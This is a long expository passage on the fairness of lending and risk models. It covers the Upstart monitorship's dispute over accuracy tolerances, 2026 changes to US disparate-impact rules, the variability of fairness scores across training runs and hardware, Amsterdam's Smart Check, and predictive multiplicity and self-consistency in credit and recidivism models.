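Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the allowance for uncertainty. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the fourth and final report, records that the two sides never resolved this disagreement.

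Upstart preferred a paired comparison. It tested both models on the same parts of the data, at least 15 times, and checked whether the difference in error was statistically distinguishable from zero. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors who supply the money are highly sensitive to errors about default and early repayment. On this view, the monitor's allowance would let in models that were demonstrably less accurate.

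Some invented scores show how the methods can disagree:

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 100 | 120 | 90 | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| Alternative's error | 105 | 125 | 95 | 135 | 115 | 115 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative is well within the monitor's range. But the alternative is 5 points worse on every part, so a paired comparison clearly shows that it is less accurate on these data.

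The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. When Upstart deploys a model, it accepts that the error may be several points higher than expected, so it can hardly argue that an alternative likely to perform within that range fails to meet its needs. The monitor added that some lenders tolerate larger drops. A lender that would keep using a model whose performance had dropped by 5% since development will struggle to explain why a fairer model with the same shortfall is unacceptable.

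The final report also warns that a company that insists on exactly equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative. The current model was found by searching for the lowest error, so most fairer models will score at least slightly worse on that measure. Even an elaborate testing programme could then leave the current model in place. Upstart maintained that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

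Upstart had the better statistical method for deciding whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor asked the more useful question, but its interval is a poor way to answer it. The interval measures how much the current model's average score varies with the choice of data, and much of that variation would affect both models alike. The interval also shrinks as testing increases. The monitor calculated that using 15 parts instead of 5 would cut the allowance from 10 points to about 5 points, which it thought was probably too narrow. Model 2 would have passed with either allowance, but by only 0.2 points with the smaller one.

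The monitor's other tests give more direct evidence of whether the difference mattered. In one, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter, and it beat the baseline on two of the five parts of the later data. However, the team had used the later loans to choose which variables to remove, so this was not an independent test. In another, Model 2 identified borrowers who would default about as well as the current model did, which suggests that the extra loans would not have harmed borrowers.

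The estimated 3.6% fall in partners' profit is the best evidence for Upstart's position. It would be a serious loss for investors, and Upstart could eventually lose their business, even though its fees would rise with the number of loans. But the estimate relies on the assumption that the current model's predictions were exactly right, which favours that model over any that disagrees with it. The estimate also could not include the profit from good borrowers whom Upstart had always refused.

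Upstart's own threshold was more practical. The company generally replaced a model only if the new one reduced the error score by at least 1 point, because smaller gains did not justify the cost of an update. This tolerance is based on business consequences and is a fair starting point for negotiation, though it would have excluded Model 2.

### Formal limits on the search

Even with an agreed tolerance, a lender or plaintiff may have trouble finding an alternative or proving that one exists. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) identifies four limits on this search.

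The first concerns hindsight. Once outcomes are known, a better model is almost always easy to describe. The lender in the first example refused 24 people in Group B who would have repaid. A rule that also approved exactly those 24 would raise accuracy from 74% to 86% and cut the gap from 40 points to 16. But nobody could have picked them out in advance, so the rule gives no way to decide on the next 200 applicants. A plaintiff needs an alternative that works on data not used to design it.

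The second limit is arithmetical, because group sizes and base rates make some combinations of accuracy and disparity impossible. For example, they set a minimum error rate for any model that satisfies demographic parity. Nobody can fault a lender for failing to find a model that achieves an impossible combination.

The third is that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of utility is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A failed search therefore does not prove that no alternative exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Laufer and colleagues also describe effective strategies for finding models with smaller disparities that need little computation.

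The last limit is that a definition based only on the business's needs and the size of the gap can allow a model that leaves consumers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. A model that narrows the gap by levelling down would meet such a definition.

### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The legal pressure to search for alternatives has weakened considerably since the Upstart monitorship ended. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that ECOA does not authorise such liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had not taken this position before in the nearly 50-year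 history of the regulations, and the rule's effective date is July 21, 2026.

The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. Earlier regulators had inferred liability for discriminatory effects from congressional reports of 1975 and 1976, which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA imposes this liability.

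Other federal bodies have moved in the same direction:

- HUD, the housing department, proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate-impact regulations.
- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its own, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
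- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

A June 2026 Justice Department opinion bears most directly on the choice of a model. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the department's Office of Legal Counsel considers the employment guidelines unconstitutional, partly because they push employers towards race-based decisions. In the office's view, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and any alternative a plaintiff proposes must be "equally effective". This is close to Upstart's position in the impasse. The opinion states the executive branch's position and is not a court ruling.

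Agencies cannot repeal statutes, however. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep analyzing disparate impact because they can still be liable under that act and many state laws. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published guidance to the same effect. The guidance, *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office), describes unjustified disparate impact as unnecessary harm to a group "even when more inclusive or less harmful options are available", which covers failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. It creates no new obligations, but the attorneys general commit to enforcing the existing ones.

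On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

For now, a lender's legal risk depends on the type of loan and where it lends. A mortgage lender can still face a federal claim that it ignored a fairer model of similar accuracy. A company that makes personal loans, as Upstart does, faces less risk from federal regulators but may still face claims from the states.

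## Whether the fairness score holds across training runs and after deployment

A lender that gives up some accuracy for a fairer model needs to know that the smaller disparity is real and will last. The measured disparity is an estimate that depends on which people are in the test data, random choices during training, how the computer rounds numbers and how the analyst defines the groups. Once the model is in use, the disparity also depends on who applies.

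### Small groups and noisy gaps

Suppose a lender tests a model on 900 applicants from Group A, of whom 540 would repay, and 100 from Group B, of whom 40 would repay. The model approves 80% of the good applicants in Group A and 70% in Group B, a gap of 10 points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 540 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.074

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the lender can't be sure which group the model favours. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 good applicants in Group B, where reversing the decision on one person moves the gap by 2.5 points. By contrast, if the model is right about 75% of the time, its overall accuracy on the same 1,000 people has a margin of error of less than 3 points. To know the gap to within 5 points, the lender would need more than eight times as many applicants.

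Reporting the gap without its sign also overstates it on average. If the model approved 80% of good applicants in both groups, a test of this size would still show an average absolute gap of about 5 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that many common summaries of disparity are too high for this reason when some groups are small, and that standard bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test data, often miss the true value. Dropping the small groups reduces the noise but leaves the model's treatment of them unchecked.

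A gap that is not statistically significant is also not evidence of fairness. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, points out that such a result can mean either that there is no disparity or that the smallest group is too small to reveal one. In the lender's test, no gap below about 15 points would be significant.

### Data splits and random seeds

Early papers on bias mitigation often reported results from a single split of the data into training and test sets. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran each method on the same ten random splits and found that the fairness scores varied surprisingly widely. On the Adult dataset, one method seemed to best balance accuracy and equal treatment of men and women, but its fairness score changed so much between splits that they thought it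 might be a poor choice. They recommended reporting results and their stability over a moderate number of splits.

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) suspected in *FairPrep* that much of this variation came from poorly fitted models, because the earlier study had left its standard classifiers at their default settings. In 1,344 runs on German Credit, tuning those settings often raised accuracy and made the fairness scores less variable. This is a good reason to tune every model before judging its stability. But tuning did not help in every case, and it cannot remove the noise from a test set as small as theirs, which had only 200 people.

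Even when the split stays the same, retraining can change the fairness score. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times on one of the newer census datasets. Its disparity, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, varied widely between runs, although its overall performance hardly changed.

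Those runs differed at random in the network's starting weights and in the order of the training cases, which the computer reshuffles on each pass through the data, or epoch. When runs had the same order but different starting weights, their fairness scores rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they had the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The order of the data therefore caused almost all the variation in the scores.

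Ganesh and colleagues trace the variation in the fairness score to groups with few training examples, for which the network's predictions are least stable. High-earning women were the smallest category in the data. Even after accuracy had levelled off, the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice as high as in any other category. The most recent batches of training data change these predictions, which changes the measured gap between groups.

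This suggested a way to measure the variation with less computation. If the latest shuffle largely determines the score, scores should vary about as much across successive epochs of one run as they do across separate runs. In their tests, the scores from 200 epochs of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final scores from 200 runs. Checking 50 epochs of one run takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed to train 50 networks. This method works only once the network's accuracy has levelled off, and it does not capture variation between data splits. It also does not work for models such as random forests, which do not train in repeated passes.

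### How to repeat the measurement

A lender comparing several methods could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the disparity measure, the groups and the decision threshold, and set some data aside for a final test.
2. Split the remaining data at random into training, validation and test sets at least ten times, using the same splits for every method.
3. Train each method on each split with several random seeds, and tune it on the validation data only.
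4. Report the mean and standard deviation of accuracy and of the signed gap, along with the number of people in each group.
5. Compare the methods split by split.
6. Check the model it intends to deploy on the data set aside at the start.

Comparing the methods on the same splits removes chance variation that the methods share, as in the earlier paired comparisons of accuracy. But random splits reuse many of the same people, so ten splits provide less evidence than ten separate datasets would.

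The final check is necessary because the lender will deploy one model, not an average of many. If 50 runs have gaps that average 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, the smallest gap will typically be about 5.5 points. Some of that advantage may be real, since the models make different decisions, but some is probably luck that will disappear on new data.

A lender that wants a more cautious figure can estimate how large the gap might be in populations slightly different from its sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) tested such a worst-case estimate by drawing 1,000 records from a credit dataset 10,000 times and training a model on each sample. The estimate was usually higher than the gap on the full dataset, so it gives some protection against a sample that understates the gap but can make a fair model look less fair than it is.

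### Numerical settings

The same trained model can make different decisions on different computers. Computers round numbers, and faster settings round them more coarsely, so a score very close to the threshold may land on either side. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, threshold and audit code fixed and changed only how the computer ran the model. They tested standard classifiers and two language models on income, employment, mortgage and hospital data.

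Strict 32-bit arithmetic on three graphics processors matched more precise 64-bit arithmetic on all 204,204 of the smaller language model's decisions. TF32, a faster setting that some software uses by default, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and the two groups of people affected only partly overlapped. These changes were too few to alter any audit result under the tests planned in advance.

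Coarser formats, which make large models cheaper to run, had more effect. Zhang and Chu audited the larger language model by sex on a task that predicts whether people are employed, and allowed gaps of up to 5 points:

| | Strict 32-bit | 8-bit (FP8) |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 45% | 54% |
| Gap in selection rates | 5.67 points | 4.17 points |
| Equalised-odds gap | 5.15 points | 3.94 points |
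| Gap in selection rates, same number selected | 5.67 points | 5.41 points |
| Equalised-odds gap, same number selected | 5.15 points | 4.81 points |

The model failed both fairness tests in 32-bit and passed both in FP8, but most of the improvement came from selecting more people. When the number selected was held constant, the FP8 model failed demographic parity, and neither gap was statistically distinguishable from its 32-bit value, so it isn't clear that FP8 made the model fairer.

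Numerical settings are less of a concern than small group sizes. At the thresholds fixed in advance, the only pass-or-fail results that changed with the settings were already uncertain, because their sampling intervals included the 5-point limit. No setting changed a result under the 80% rule of thumb for selection ratios. Still, a lender should audit its model on the hardware and software it will actually use, and repeat the audit when either changes. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the company under audit, list the acceptable configurations in advance and report the range of results across them separately from sampling error.

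### Picking a favourable evaluation

People can change a fairness score much more by choosing how to calculate it. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, then evaluated each model in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared white people with everyone else or compared every racial group separately, whether they left out certain groups, and whether they used the full test data or a subset, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens.

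Simson and colleagues measured the equalised-odds gap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no gap. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9 depending on how the model was evaluated. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full data with every group counted separately, and 0 under another evaluation. They call it "fairness hacking" when someone chooses an evaluation to make a discriminatory model look fair.

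Tiny groups probably explain much of this wide range. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data. If only one member of a group has the relevant outcome, that group's true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, so the largest gap between any two groups will often be close to 1. But an analyst could still manipulate the score by leaving groups out, because a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which groups are missing.

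One remedy is a multiverse analysis, which calculates the fairness score under every plausible combination of design choices and reports the full range. In one such analysis of 61,440 combinations, the method of balancing the training and test sets explained about 38% of the variance in the score, and its interaction with the decision cut-off explained another 31%. A random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices, so a team need not train tens of thousands of models.

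### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for further investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave journalists several versions of the model and data on the model's results for a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

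The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports traced how this changed:

| Stage | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Original model, tested on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as often as others |
| After the city reweighted the training data | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
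| Live pilot, June to August 2023 | Dutch citizens more than non-Dutch citizens; women 22% more than men |

Before the pilot finished, the city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, the bias mostly reversed direction. The model also led to more investigations but was barely better at finding applications that merited investigation. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

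Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Lighthouse Reports thinks this difference probably led the model to flag too many people, but that it does not obviously explain the reversal. The labels also depended on investigators' subjective judgement, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot lasted three months and the published comparison gives no sampling intervals.

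### When the population changes

Some fairness measures are more vulnerable than others to a change in base rates. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case in which each group's base rate changes but people with a given outcome look the same to the model as before. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalised odds still does. Approval rates change, because

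approval rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would default in Group A, and 90% and 40% in Group B. If 60% of Group A's applicants and 40% of Group B's would repay, the model approves 60% of each group and so satisfies demographic parity. If a recession then reduces Group B's repayment rate to 20%, the same model will approve only 50% of that group, a gap of 10 percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other.

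Amsterdam's measure also depends on base rates, since it equals (1 − base rate) × FPR. But a fall in base rates alone would probably have led the model to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often, and in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants merited investigation. At those base rates, a model that wrongly flags the same share of each group has a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates then fell to a similar low level, the model would wrongly flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants.

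When the assumption holds, a lender can estimate the new base rates from current applicants without waiting to see who repays, and adjust its thresholds. Asiaee and Aryan tested this on Adult after resampling the data to change the base rates. In one test, the adjustment cut the gap in positive decisions from 18.9 points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The resampling ensured that the assumption held, but it may not hold when base rates change in practice.

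In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked fairness over a much longer period in US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter through 2023 on more than 1.5 million later cases. Gaps by race and sex drifted both in the original models and in versions the team recalibrated when overall performance declined. Recalibration sometimes restored fairness and sometimes made the gaps worse, so an update that improves a model overall still needs a separate fairness check.

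Even this large dataset gave imprecise estimates for small groups. The 2013 test set had about 34,000 cases, but fewer than 8% of the year's operations were on women. The pneumonia model's true positive rate was 18 percentage points lower for women than for men, with an interval from 1 to 34 points. Shorter monitoring periods, such as quarters, reveal changes sooner but make estimates less precise because they contain fewer people from each group.

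### Stable but unfair

A fairness score can be stable across training runs however large the disparity is. For example, a lender could retrain a model 50 times and find a 40-point gap in approval rates every time. A model that refuses every applicant would be equally stable, with a gap of zero.

Repeating the training also cannot reveal an error that every run shares. If managers undervalued applicants from Group B, retraining on their decisions will reproduce the bias. If every run uses the same test set with only 40 good applicants from Group B, more runs will not make those 40 people more representative. The gap can also stay the same while individual decisions change. For example, one run may approve 20 people in Group B and the next may approve a different 20.

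## Whether individuals get consistent decisions

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In each group, 30 are clearly good risks, 30 are clearly bad risks and 40 have an even chance of repaying. Each time the lender retrains its model on a new sample of past loans, the model approves the 30 good risks and 20 of the 40 borderline applicants, but which 20 varies from model to model. The gap in approval rates is always zero and the expected accuracy never changes, so all these models sit at the same point on the accuracy-disparity plot. Yet any two of them make different decisions for an average of 20 in every 100 applicants.

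Equally accurate models can give the same person different decisions, a problem called predictive multiplicity. It is the drawback of the variety among models that lets a lender pick a fairer one.

### Measuring self-consistency

Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process, trained on different samples, agree about a person. The measure comes from *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, which Cooper, Lee and colleagues published in its final form in 2024. To estimate it, they train B models and count how many vote each way on a person, B₀ for one decision and B₁ for the other:

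self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Self-consistency is one minus the share of all pairs of models that disagree. With 101 models there are 5,050 pairs. If the models split 50 to 51, then 2,550 pairs disagree and self-consistency is 0.495. It falls just below 0.5 because no model is paired with itself. If they split 90 to 11, then 990 pairs disagree and self-consistency is 0.804. The scale is easy to misread, because a score just under 0.7 means that 82 of the 101 models agree.

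Self-consistency does not depend on the true outcome, so a training process can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. It is a property of the training process rather than of any one model, so a lender can't determine it by inspecting the model it has deployed.

A lender usually has only one dataset, so Cooper and colleagues imitate fresh samples with the bootstrap:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
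2. Draw 101 new training sets at random, with replacement, from the training part.
3. Train one model on each, with the same settings.
4. Run all 101 models on the same test cases and count the votes for each person.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for ten different splits.

With random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so whether the model predicted that those people would reoffend was close to a coin toss. The distribution of self-consistency was almost identical for white and non-white defendants.

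On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but the models were less consistent about men than about women. The shares of men and women below a given level of self-consistency differed by 12.7 percentage points, averaged over the possible levels. On COMPAS, the average difference by race was 0.7 points. The greater consistency on Adult does not necessarily benefit women, because the forests predicted a high income for about 10% of women and 30% of men, so much of the agreement about women was probably on predictions of low income.

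The amount of arbitrariness also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Cooper and colleagues ran several on newer census data from California, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000:

| Algorithm | Error of a single model | People with self-consistency below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 22% | about 1% |
| Random forest | about 22% | about a third |
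| Decision tree | about 25% | about half |

Logistic regression and random forests were equally accurate, but about a third of people got a doubtful decision under a random forest, compared with almost nobody under logistic regression. A lender that compared them only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. The difference was similar but weaker on COMPAS, where about 23% of people were below 0.75 under logistic regression and 54% under random forests.

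### An ensemble that can abstain

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by majority vote. Voting makes decisions more stable but treats a 51-to-50 split the same as a unanimous vote. Cooper and colleagues instead let the ensemble abstain when a person's self-consistency falls below a chosen minimum. In their tests the minimum was 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree.

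This can produce many abstentions, so they also tried a nested version in which each of the 101 voters is an ensemble that decides by majority. The error rates below cover only the people each ensemble classified. All the models are random forests.

| | Error, single models | Error, ensemble | Abstentions, ensemble | Error, nested ensemble | Abstentions, nested ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
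| Adult, women | 9.0% | 4.2% | 11.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Adult, men | 21.2% | 10.7% | 28.4% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| COMPAS, non-white | 36.9% | 23.3% | 53.9% | 32.3% | 10.6% |
| COMPAS, white | 35.9% | 23.9% | 53.6% | 30.2% | 10.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from setting aside the hard cases. On Adult, the error rate was close to 40% among people on whom the simpler ensemble abstained. Someone, such as a loan officer or judge, still has to decide those cases and may be no more accurate or consistent than the models were.

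On Adult, the abstention rate for men was two and a half times the rate for women. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is better than giving men more arbitrary and less accurate predictions, and they report that such unequal rates were rare across their datasets. Whether it is better depends on what follows an abstention. A careful review may help an applicant, but if a lender quietly treated "no prediction" as a refusal, unequal abstention rates would lead to unequal approval rates.

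Equal abstention rates can also hide differences in the ratings each group receives. On COMPAS, the simpler ensemble abstained on about 54% of defendants in each racial group. It gave about 21% of all non-white defendants a firm high-risk rating and 25% a firm low-risk one, compared with about 10% and 37% of all white defendants.

### Whether the benchmarks are already fair

Cooper and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from these experiments. They report that once they accounted for arbitrariness, all but two of the benchmarks were close to fair without any bias mitigation method, with Adult one of the exceptions. On COMPAS, for example, they give a gap in false positive rates of 1.8 to 3 points for their logistic regression ensembles. If this is right, much of the unfairness that earlier papers tried to remove came from judging a handful of unstable models.

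The paper's tables do not support this for COMPAS. For non-white defendants, they list a false positive rate of 14.7%, a false negative rate of 18.3% and a total error rate of 33.0% for single logistic regression models. The total is exactly the sum of the other two rates, which is possible only if both are shares of the whole group. Equalised odds and the paper's own definition instead use shares of the people with a given outcome, such as those who did not reoffend.

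The same tables contain enough information to convert the figures. The share of each group that reoffended equals the share rated high-risk, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. For non-white defendants that is 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3, or 48.9%, so the proper false positive rate is 14.7/51.1, or about 29%. For white defendants it is about 21%. The conversion is approximate because it uses averages over many models, but the differences are too large for that to matter:

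| Gap between racial groups, COMPAS | Single models | Ensemble | Nested ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, as printed | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| False positive rate, converted | 8 points | 9 points | 7 points |
| False negative rate, as printed | 2.4 points | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| False negative rate, converted | 16 points | 21 points | 18 points |

Non-white defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be flagged, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely to be missed. ProPublica criticized the same pattern in 2016, and the ensembles did not remove it. The gap between the two groups in the share rated high-risk also grew. With random forests, it rose from 13.0 points for single models to 24.3 points among the people the simpler ensemble still classified.

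The claim holds up on some other data. When converted in the same way, the logistic regression results for credit card default in Taiwan, compared by sex, and for employment in California, compared by race, have gaps of about 2 points or less. But the single models had gaps that small too, so the small gaps did not come from reducing arbitrariness. The evidence that inconsistency is widespread is much stronger than the evidence that unfairness disappears when inconsistency does.

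### When bias mitigation makes decisions less consistent

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that the models left after imposing a fairness constraint can agree with each other less often, even though the constraint rules out some models.

The simplest example is a classifier with one threshold on one feature. Without a constraint, the single most accurate threshold is 0. Its disparity, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, is 0.15. Suppose the decision-maker requires a disparity of at most 0.1. That rules out 0, and two thresholds, one below 0 and one above, tie for the fewest errors among those still allowed. Anyone whose feature value lies between them gets a different decision depending on which one the developer chooses.

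The constraint has removed the middle of the range and left acceptable models on both sides. The set of acceptable models is therefore not convex, which means that a model halfway between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable.

Long and colleagues also prove that accuracy and group fairness cannot limit the disagreement unless the models are perfect. For example, if five models each misclassify 20% of every group, and no two misclassify the same person, then all five are equally accurate in every group, but every person gets a different decision from one model than from the other four. This is a worst case, and real models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

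The researchers trained ten baseline models for each algorithm on the same data, varying only the random seed, and then applied several bias mitigation methods to each model. One dataset was a sample of 50,000 students from ENEM, the Brazilian college entrance exam, and the task was to predict whether a student's humanities score was high or low. Mitigation cut the disparity from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%, which looks like an excellent trade-off on the usual plot of accuracy against disparity.

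Under two of the methods, students' scores varied less between seeds than before for the more stable half of students and much more for the other half. In one of the student-performance experiments, about half of the students got consistent predictions after mitigation, while for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. A third method produced models that agreed on the predictions for about 90% of the ENEM students. Changing how strongly a method enforced fairness made little difference to the variation, so the risk of inconsistent decisions seems to come more from the choice of method than from fairness itself.

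Most of these results use the standard deviation of a person's score across models, which probably exaggerates the increase. Long and colleagues note that mitigated models tended to give scores near 0 or 1. Suppose five baseline models score an applicant at 0.48 and five at 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, half the models reject the applicant, but the standard deviation is only 0.02. If mitigation pushes the lower scores to 0 and the higher ones to 1, the standard deviation rises to 0.53 even though all ten decisions stay the same. A lender that wants to know whether mitigation has made its decisions less consistent should compare the decisions themselves, for instance by calculating self-consistency before and after mitigation.

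### Averaging the models

The remedy that Long and colleagues propose is to average the scores of many mitigated models and apply the threshold to the average. If two teams each build such an ensemble from m independently trained models, the probability that their scores for a given person differ by ν or more is at most

4 × e^(−ν²m/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, but it is loose for small differences. To guarantee less than a 5% chance of a 0.1-point difference in score, each team would need almost 900 models. In the experiments, however, ensembles of only 30 models on the ENEM data, and 17 on a survey of American high-school students, were enough to keep the least stable scores from varying more than they had before mitigation. The ensembles' disparity also stayed low.

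That only returns arbitrariness to its original level. Similar scores can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the guarantee for decisions also requires that few people have an average score near 0.5. There is also no proof that an average of fair models is fair, for the same reason that a threshold halfway between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable. The lender therefore has to measure the ensemble's own disparity.

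### Equal variability as a fairness measure

*Detecting trade-offs between fairness, stability, and accuracy* (2025) proposes treating equal variability between groups as a fairness measure in its own right, alongside low variability for everyone. Its open-source software adds stability measurements to model development, which the paper argues help narrow a large set of similarly accurate models to one or a few.

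The test must require low variability as well as equal variability across groups, because equality alone is easy to satisfy. The COMPAS forests would almost perfectly meet a requirement of equal variability by race, even though nearly a quarter of defendants received decisions that were effectively random. A lender could also equalise variability by making decisions less consistent for the group that gets more consistent ones, which would be another form of levelling down.

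### A prison risk tool in Catalonia

Inconsistency on this scale is not inevitable. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison after release. They used records of 17,542 releases to train simple scoring models, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor. They then looked for models that had smaller gaps in error rates between groups and an error within one percentage point of the best model's.

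The search produced 78 models. Although their points differed considerably, pairs of models agreed on average about 91% of the 1,881 people released in 2019, and nearly 70% of those people got the same prediction from every model. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Average agreement was far above the theoretical minimum that Singh and Castillo derive, which is 54% for 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the error rate of their ordinary scoring models.

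The 91% is not directly comparable with the COMPAS results, because all 78 models learned from the same training data. Resampling the data would probably have revealed more disagreement. The models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never giving a lower risk score for a worse record. Singh and Castillo suggest that these conditions may have kept the predictions similar.

For the remaining disagreements they propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the 2019 releases, the policy performed as follows:

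| | Ordinary scoring models | Lowest score from the 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not return | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among those who did return | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The policy gives fewer people a wrong high-risk rating but misses nearly twice as many people who return to prison. Part of the gain in accuracy has little to do with arbitrariness. About 55% of the people in the training data returned to prison, compared with 29% in 2019, because nobody could yet confirm that recently released people would stay out. The ordinary models therefore overestimated risk, and almost any rule that lowered scores would have improved accuracy.

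The policy also depends on how many models the developer finds. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so nearly everyone would count as low-risk if the set were large and varied enough. An authority would have to fix the set in advance and justify its size.

In Catalonia, as in many places, staff make the final assessment and can depart from the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, points out that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether disagreement between models affects the decisions people make. Staff might correct arbitrary scores or follow them.

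### Whether arbitrary decisions are wrong

Cooper and colleagues consider arbitrariness intuitively unfair and a threat to the legitimacy of automated decisions. They chose the term "self-consistency" partly because it echoes the legal ideal that judgments should not contradict one another. If half of the models would approve an applicant whom the lender refused, the applicant can reasonably ask why, and the reason is which training sample the lender happened to draw.

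In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that arbitrariness is morally wrong in itself only in special circumstances. A court is a plausible example, since a defendant is entitled to a decision based on reasons. A private lender that refuses a borderline applicant for no good reason may have made a poor choice without wronging anyone, particularly if the applicant can borrow elsewhere.

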